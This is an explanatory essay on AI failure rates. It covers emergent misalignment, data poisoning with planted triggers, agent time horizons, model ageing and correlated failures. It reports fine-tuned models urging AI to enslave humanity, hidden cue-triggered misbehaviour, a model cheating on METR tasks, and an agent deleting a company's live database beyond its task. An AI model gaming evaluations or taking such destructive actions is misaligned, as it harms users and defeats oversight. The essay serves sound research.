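They then checked whether the failures were flukes. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version. Except in the mathematics searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. So the failure probability p may be tiny across all use but much higher for certain prompts and close rewordings of them.

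Some rewordings removed a failure completely. Haiku 4.5 answered no all 20 times it was asked "Is 2+5=7?", but it never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which wordings failed.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI do not publish their post-training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. About 250 of its training examples asked when someone invented something they had not invented, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the replies rightly corrected the mistake. The finished model also denied true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did this less often when the researchers retrained it with fewer of these corrections or added questions about true inventions. The retraining results are much stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation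 in the data would be.

Formatting had similar effects. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets contained many prompts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many answers that used a software tool. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model try to use the tool 50% more often. It had no access to the tool, so it invented the results, and its accuracy fell. Rewriting 1,500 reasoning problems in the style of a data-extraction dataset shortened the model's answers by 70% on average and reduced its accuracy by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, was barely affected.

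Versions of Tülu 3 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters all learned the accidental associations, the smallest most consistently. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, strengthened some associations and weakened others. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models. People using the finished chat product should therefore see fewer of these failures than the searches found.

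The accuracy of training data is a poor predictor of these failures. The corrections about James Watt were accurate, but the data had too few similar questions with a true premise. Adding more of those questions helped, but relabelling the data would not have.

### Narrow bad training and broad harmful behaviour

Flawed data can also produce failures much worse than anything in the data. In 2025 Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with insecure code that carried no warning. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave unacceptable answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley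 and co-authors called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned on a test of 44 prompts, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and it is harder for a developer to spot.

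Other researchers have found high rates too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases, when tested with 168 prompts outside the field of training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 0% to 40.7%. Insecure code has a less consistent effect. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), earlier work on the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families found that it caused emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for coding.

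### What happens when good data dilute the bad

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code produced only mild misalignment when it made up 75% of the examples. They warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because much smaller fractions of planted data had changed models' behaviour in earlier studies.

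Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that diluting insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations can also hide misalignment without removing it. When they asked the original study's test questions normally, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time after training on any of the mixtures with up to 90% insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0% for the mixture with 90% insecure code and 22.3% for the one with 20%. For GPT-4.1, these rates were 43.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code.

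The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

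Dilution therefore lowered the failure probability much more on standard questions than on prompts near the cue. A developer who ran only the standard test would see a failure rate near zero and miss a group of prompts on which about one answer in five is harmful.

Repairs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar amount of correct health advice. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, models could still misbehave on prompts with coding cues. Correcting the flawed examples may work better. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) found that replacing a quarter of the bad medical answers with correct ones reduced misalignment more than deleting them.

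### Explanations and objections

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters, or personas, that a model learns from ordinary text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice about cars makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, which lowers the loss. But the same character would also give bad advice about money and medicine.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features. One feature, active on speech by morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the standard test still showed no misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning. In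 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web text about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, such as by turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

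The distance result fits the fishing-trip experiment well and makes a complete switch of character unlikely. But it mostly predicts which prompts get bad answers, and a persona could still help explain why those answers are malicious instead of just wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts are probably less predictable than the correlation suggests.

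Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to how misalignment is measured. Many studies use about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten. Rescoring the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs moved the misalignment rate from 3.7% to 12.9%. Harmless but odd training data also produced misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B, at rates of 5.88% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for toilet humour. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful data has an effect of its own. Rates of 20% to 40% are much harder to explain this way, especially since Wang and colleagues found no such effect from training on correct advice.

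### Why a larger dataset may not dilute planted documents

Diluting corrupted documents with more training text may not protect a model against deliberate corruption. Souly and co-authors reported in 2025 that a roughly constant number of planted documents was enough to give language models a hidden behaviour across the model sizes they tested, even though the larger models trained on more text and the planted documents made up a smaller share of it.

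The mistake in the dilution argument is to compare the planted documents with the whole dataset. A hidden behaviour appears only after some cue, and what matters is how often other documents show normal behaviour after the same cue. If k planted documents and c clean ones contain it, a learner that simply copied frequencies would misbehave after the cue with probability

k/(k + c)

Suppose k is 100. If the cue appears in one in 100,000 clean documents, then c is 10 in a dataset of a million documents and 10,000 in a dataset of a billion, so dilution lowers the probability from 91% to 1%. If no clean document contains the cue, c is zero and the probability is 100% in both datasets. Real networks do more than copy frequencies and need enough repetitions to learn anything, which may be why the required number, though roughly constant, is more than one.

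Ai2 accidentally produced a similar effect in Tülu 3. Only 220 of the 940,000 post-training examples were about who made the model, yet it sometimes attributed other companies' models to Ai2. Hardly any of the other examples dealt with the makers of AI models, so the dataset's size did not prevent the error.

Planting errors deliberately has much less advantage over random errors when the aim is to weaken an image classifier everywhere. Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniformly random label errors harm robustness nearly as much as the worst possible choice of the same number of errors, given slightly more data and slightly larger changes to the inputs. The advantage comes from concentrating bad data on one cue, where the same number of random errors would be too scattered to matter.

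Planted failures are hard to find by testing because the hidden behaviour may be almost certain after the cue and absent otherwise, so how often it occurs depends almost entirely on how often the cue appears. Checking a random sample of the training data is also unlikely to help, because a dataset can contain enough planted documents to cause the failure and still be more than 99.999% clean.

Souly and co-authors studied simple behaviours in models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the number of planted documents needed may not stay constant for larger models or more complicated behaviours. If it does stay constant, a developer who gathers text from more sources gives a saboteur more places to plant the same few documents.

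## How soon failures arrive during a task and over months of use

An agent, a language model that works through a task by itself, may take hundreds of steps to repair a program or plan a trip, whereas a classifier makes one decision about each photograph. A mistake at any step can spoil the agent's result, so its chance of success depends on the length of the task. A survival curve, S(t), gives the chance that the agent has made no fatal mistake by point t in the task.

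### A constant hazard rate

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Suppose an agent that has succeeded up to point t fails in the next short stretch, dt, with probability λ · dt. Then

S(t + dt) = S(t) · (1 − λ · dt)

so the curve falls by the same proportion over every stretch of the same length, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt). If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, λ is (ln 2)/h and

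S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, with h as their half-life. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the model to results from METR, a research nonprofit that times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. Here, t is the time a person needs for the task.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. The longest task with a success rate of at least q is

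t_q = h · log₂(1/q)

which is about 0.32h for 80%, 0.15h for 90% and 0.015h for 99%. Each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. So an agent with a half-life of ten hours is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% length of 15 minutes and a 50% length of 59 minutes. The ratio of the two is 0.25, which is close to the curve's prediction of 0.32 given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord also says that dividing the hazard rate by k at every point makes the lengths at all success rates k times longer, whatever the shape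 of the curve.

### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard choice when the hazard rate may change. With h again as the median length,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If the shape, κ, is 1, this is Ord's curve. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls in proportion to t^(κ−1), so an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

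The length at success rate q is now

t_q = h · (log₂(1/q))^(1/κ)

With a shape of 0.6, the 80% length is 0.32^(1/0.6), or about 0.15, times the median length. This is less than half of what a constant hazard gives. The table shows the lengths for an agent or person with a median of ten hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
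| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours | 65 hours |

A lower shape parameter is worse for people who need high reliability but better for those who can accept occasional success on a very long task. The 0.4-second figure is also a reason not to extrapolate the curve too far, since few if any software tasks are that short.

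Ord accepted Hamilton's finding because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would be weak evidence, since a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a special case of it with one.

It is less clear that the Weibull curve is the right one. Hamilton compared it with METR's logistic curve on 14 language models, and each fit seven of them better. The curves give similar task lengths for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at the highest rates Hamilton's Weibull lengths were 10 to 100 times shorter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but is deeply uncertain about the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. According to Hamilton, telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Almost none of those tasks could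 be broken, because if 2% were, even a perfect agent would score 98% and its estimated 99% length would be zero.

In March, METR (2026) tried the Weibull and about ten other curves, and most of those it singled out, including the Weibull, predicted held-out tasks about equally well. METR also showed that a few failures can strongly affect a fitted curve. When it counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% length almost doubled. But its 50% length, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results, because the curve could now be steeper.

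### Why the hazard could fall without agents getting safer

Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that models get better as they go on. Another explanation, which Ord had already raised in a footnote, is that tasks differ in difficulty and the hard ones tend to fail earlier. Suppose half of a set of long tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, each with a constant hazard. After five hours, the agent is still on course in 3% of the hard tasks and 71% of the easy ones. Nearly all the remaining tasks are easy, so the average hazard has dropped from 0.38 to 0.10 per hour, even though the hazard of each task stayed the same.

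METR's data make this explanation plausible. GPT-5 has a 50% length of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run. A single half-life per model can't produce that pattern. METR records only whether each run passed or failed, not when a failed run went wrong, so its data can show how success varies with task length but not whether the hazard rises or falls within a task.

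The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how much work it requires of an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Neither a Weibull curve nor a constant hazard would produce this plateau.

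### The newest time horizons

METR calls the 50% length a model's time horizon. Its suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained and scored automatically. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Only five of those times come from timing people, and METR estimated the other 26. The following figures are from *METR Benchmarking*, by the technology site Metavert, which used METR's data file as of October 2026.

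| Model | 50% length | 80% length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

All six ratios are below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts, and most are close to the 0.15 of a Weibull curve with shape 0.6. This supports the Weibull only weakly, because METR read both lengths off its logistic curve, and failures on very short tasks can distort that curve. The individual figures are also rough. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

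The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In METR's current fit, the 50% length doubles about every 129 days, and METR says the 80% trend is very similar. If lengths at every success rate keep doubling at that pace, the 99% length will reach any given value about 2.2 years after the 50% length does under a constant hazard, and about 3.6 years after with a shape of 0.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that various ways of handling errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

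Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Capabilities kept growing exponentially on some measures, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

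Failures may come much sooner in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated estimate of the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which starts from an index of other benchmarks instead of METR's tasks. Some workplace requests are also impossible to complete, an objection Naam lists, but it would take a lot of them to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

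### When one mistake leads to more

The tasks discussed so far end after one fatal mistake. In many others, the agent carries on after a mistake, but in a situation it would not otherwise have reached.

Consider a network that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a careful driver. In situations like those in the recordings, it makes a mistake at a fraction ε of steps. If mistakes had no consequences, it would make εT of them over T steps. But a mistake may take the car to the edge of the road, where the careful driver never went, so no recording shows how to get back. In the worst case, the network then makes a mistake at every remaining step. If the first mistake comes at step k, the total is T − k + 1, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

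Σ ε · (T − k + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that when a model imitates an expert for T steps, its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most about εT², where ε is the model's chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert would encounter. They also proved that the excess can grow with the square of T. When ε is one in 1,000, the worst case averages about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if mistakes don't affect later steps.

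The number of mistakes can grow with the square of T because the network can't recover from them. Working with Gordon in 2011, Ross and Bagnell let the network act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it had reached, and added the answers to the training data. With this method, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T if a few good steps are enough to undo any mistake. The added answers make the training data more complete in a way that more recordings of careful driving would not.

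### Experiments with language models

Next-word training is also a form of imitation. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, but during a long task it has to continue text it wrote itself.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the right total in fewer than half of the trials.

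If accuracy per turn were constant at p, a model would have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns without an error, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make the manageable task ten times longer. However, measured accuracy was lower on later turns than on earlier ones.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were no less sensitive to errors in the history.

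Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and they could handle far more words in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed with as few as four words when it had to answer directly. Its reasoning counterpart R1 handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can presumably handle more.

The falling accuracy is compatible with Hamilton's falling hazard rate. A hazard rate measures the risk of a first failure, so it excludes any decline caused by earlier errors in the history. Only the decline that occurs with an error-free history counts as a rising hazard. Hamilton also compared many different tasks, whereas Sinha and colleagues followed one kind of task from start to finish. Agents could become more error-prone during each run while the average hazard across a mixed set of tasks still falls.

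How many steps an agent can manage depends heavily on the kind of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a robot-like agent that reliably moves a coloured cube but fails completely when a task needs three such steps in a row. Web-browsing agents can cope with similar numbers of steps. The paper attributes such declines to small errors compounding, but that can't fully explain this failure, because an error rate of 5% per step would still leave 86% of three-step tasks successful. The later steps must be much harder than the first, perhaps because of how the earlier ones leave the scene.

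In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a start-up for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns. Some clients were hostile and the payroll kept growing, so a bad early decision made later ones harder. Of 12 models, only three consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million. Each model had only three runs, too few to estimate how often a good model goes bankrupt.

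The number of steps in a finished run can also be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80, so some runs are long because they went wrong. Its main example is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An agent's hazard per step is a poor measure of harm when nearly all the harm can come from two steps in 98. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), which reviewed 1,547 papers, lists it as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

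### How a fixed model ages

A model's parameters do not wear out, but its failure probability p can still rise for months or years because the world changes. New products and slang appear, hospitals replace their scanners, and answers that were once right may become wrong.

In 2022, Vela and co-authors trained four standard types of model, including a neural network, on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tested each model at increasing times after training. Quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, others worked well for a long time and then broke down suddenly, and for some the errors became more variable. Different models trained on the same data could age differently, so changes in the world were not the only cause. The models were small and predicted numbers, so the 91% shouldn't be read as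 a rate for today's language models.

Larger models also become less accurate as their training data gets older. Garg and co-authors reported in 2023 that CLIP, whose training data ended in 2020, was about 8% less accurate at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022 than similar models trained on newer data. In 2024, Dai and co-authors tested language models on questions about future events, generated from each day's news, and found that accuracy declined as the models' training data became older. Giving the models recent news articles could raise their accuracy but did not remove the decline.

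Whether accuracy declines gradually or suddenly depends partly on how many inputs change at once. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on familiar kinds of input and 40% accurate on new kinds. If the share of new kinds grows from zero by half a percentage point each month, it reaches 6% after a year, and overall accuracy falls to 91.7%. If the owner replaces the camera that supplies every input, accuracy can drop to 40% in a day.

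Average accuracy gives poor warning of rare failures in either case. If p starts at one in a million and rises by another one in a million every six months, it reaches seven in a million after three years, and the total number of failures is four times the number estimated from the first weeks. Average accuracy falls by only 0.0006 percentage points over those three years, which no monitoring system would detect.

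### What retraining does

Retraining on recent data makes a model's training distribution match its inputs again. If accuracy declines by g points a month and each retraining fully restores it, retraining every R months leaves an average accuracy loss of gR/2 points, so retraining twice as often halves the loss. Retraining works well against gradual decline. When a model breaks suddenly, however, engineers have to notice the failure and collect examples of the new conditions before they can retrain it, and the model keeps failing in the meantime unless somebody switches it off.

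Continuing to train the existing model is the method that needs the least computing. Garg and co-authors found that doing so while replaying old data took 2.5 times less computing than training from scratch. Replaying old data matters especially for rare cases, because an event that happens once a decade will usually be missing from the latest year of data. A model retrained on only that year may handle the event worse than the old model did.

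Retraining can also cause sudden failures. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested two 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether given numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Training can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests, so a retrained model may match the old one's average score and still fail on different rare inputs. Evidence about the old model's rare failures, including evidence from years of safe use, therefore may not apply to the new one.

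## What makes a failure severe and how one fault spreads

The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of a failure by the harm it does. For an agent that breaks a rule, this is

R = P(violation) · E[severity | violation]

The second factor is the average harm among violations only. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this formula to AI but adds that severity in AI agents is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

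### When one failure outweighs the rest

Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times, and 999 of the failures cost $100 each while one costs $10 million. The total loss is $10,099,900, and the largest failure accounts for 99% of it. The average loss per failure is about $10,100, which is a hundred times the cost of a typical failure and a thousandth of the cost of the worst one.

The average is also hard to estimate. A developer who investigates 100 of these failures, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of seeing only the cheap ones and estimating the average at $100, which is about a hundred times too low. If the sample includes the expensive failure, the estimate is about $100,000, or about ten times too high.

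Real losses come in many sizes. A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss S exceeds s is

P(S > s) = (s₀/s)^α

where s₀ is the smallest possible loss. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the worst fraction q of failures causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total loss. The worst 1% of failures then cause 10% of the loss when α is 2, 22% when it is 1.5 and 66% when it is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average of a sample tends to keep growing as more failures come in.

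Public incident reports are a poor guide to α for AI agents, because journalists cover disasters and hardly anyone reports a $100 mistake. We also can't use them to estimate the probability of a violation because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they rarely record how much people were using the system.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several kinds of reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

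Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, made their tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was, and used a language model to look for rules the agents had broken.

| Property | What it means | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Outcomes varied in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
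| Robustness | Accuracy holds up when tools fail or when data formats or wording change | Most models coped well with failing tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its results | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Violations are rare and mild | The newest models broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity |

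A task's outcome consistency is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The score measures how reliably a user can expect the same outcome again, whether success or failure.

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of this average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well overall.

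Their safety score has a similar problem. It is one minus the risk R, with severity set at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one, so a catastrophe counts at most four times as much as a minor violation. If the 999 failures costing $100 count as minor and the $10 million failure as serious, the expensive failure raises average severity only from 0.25 to 0.251. The test is also too small to find very rare disasters. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs, which have about a 1.3% chance of including a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs.

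Pan and colleagues keep the same four properties and add two more, recoverability and governability. A system is recoverable if people can detect, stop, reverse or contain its failures. They suggest measuring this by the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and how often a rollback works. A system is governable if people can audit and constrain its decisions over time. Recoverability matters most for severity, since the same mistaken deletion may set a business back a few minutes if it has a recent backup and ruin it if it doesn't.

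### Why better models may not prevent the worst harms

Rabanser and colleagues found the lowest violation rates in the most capable models, so capability does seem to help. But the violation rate can fall with almost no reduction in total harm. Suppose a new version of the agent with 1,000 failures avoids 900 of the cheap ones but not the expensive one. It fails 90% less often, but the total loss falls by less than 1%, and the average cost of a failure rises from about $10,100 to about $100,000. Developers could easily produce this kind of improvement, because common mistakes show up in tests and most rare ones do not.

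People also trust better models with higher-stakes work. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, at an average cost of $100, the expected loss is $1 per task. Its successor may break a rule in only 0.1% of tasks, but if its owner has given it access to live systems where the average violation costs $10,000, the expected loss rises to $10 per task.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments on hierarchies in which one agent delegates work to others. In some of these hierarchies, agents broke authorisation rules more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more tasks.

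### How an agent deleted a live database

PocketOS is a small company that supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. It then used a powerful access token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, which was a request to delete a storage volume.

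| Time after the command | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 seconds | The live database and its backups are gone |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane has alerted Railway's chief executive |
| More than 30 hours | PocketOS still doesn't have its data back |
| About three days | Railway has recovered the data |

Four conditions made the mistake so harmful. The agent had far more permission than its task required, because its token worked on live systems as well as the test version. Railway's API carried out the command without asking for confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion destroyed both. The deletion also took effect at once. Railway had a feature that delayed deletions by 48 hours, but Tom's Hardware reports that commands sent through the API bypassed it.

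The agent also acted with unwarranted confidence. According to Information Age, it later wrote to Crane that it "didn't verify" what the command would do. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent checked first.

Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and it deleted the data anyway. Such rules can make a bad action less likely, but they don't limit the damage once the agent breaks them. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the same mistake would have deleted only PocketOS's test data. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. They also recommend sending every consequential action through a separate gate that the agent can't switch off.

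Railway recovered the data, so the final loss was much smaller than it first appeared. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS, but a permanent loss would have been much worse because the most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. Most of the public details come from Crane and Railway, who each had a stake in who was blamed, though they agree on the command and its immediate effect.

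Asking a person to approve the actions an agent doubts would help only if the agent is less confident when it is more likely to fail. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence on every one. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help decide which tasks a person should review. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, the confidence scores of some of the newest models distinguished failures from successes less well than those of earlier models.

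### When copies of a model fail together

Copies of a network have the same parameters, so an unusual situation that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. If n copies each fail with probability p on a given day, the expected number of failures is np, whether or not they fail together. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number is spread around that average, is

np(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

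where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. Suppose that n is 1,000 and p is one in 1,000, which gives an average of one failure a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If ρ is 1, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and then every copy fails at once. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance 11 times larger.

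Correlated failures can do more total harm than independent ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. For example, drivers can go around one stalled car, but a thousand cars stalling at once can block a city.

The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 came close to this. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). The power failed at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo had hundreds of cars there, and some stopped before the dark signals and others in the middle of junctions.

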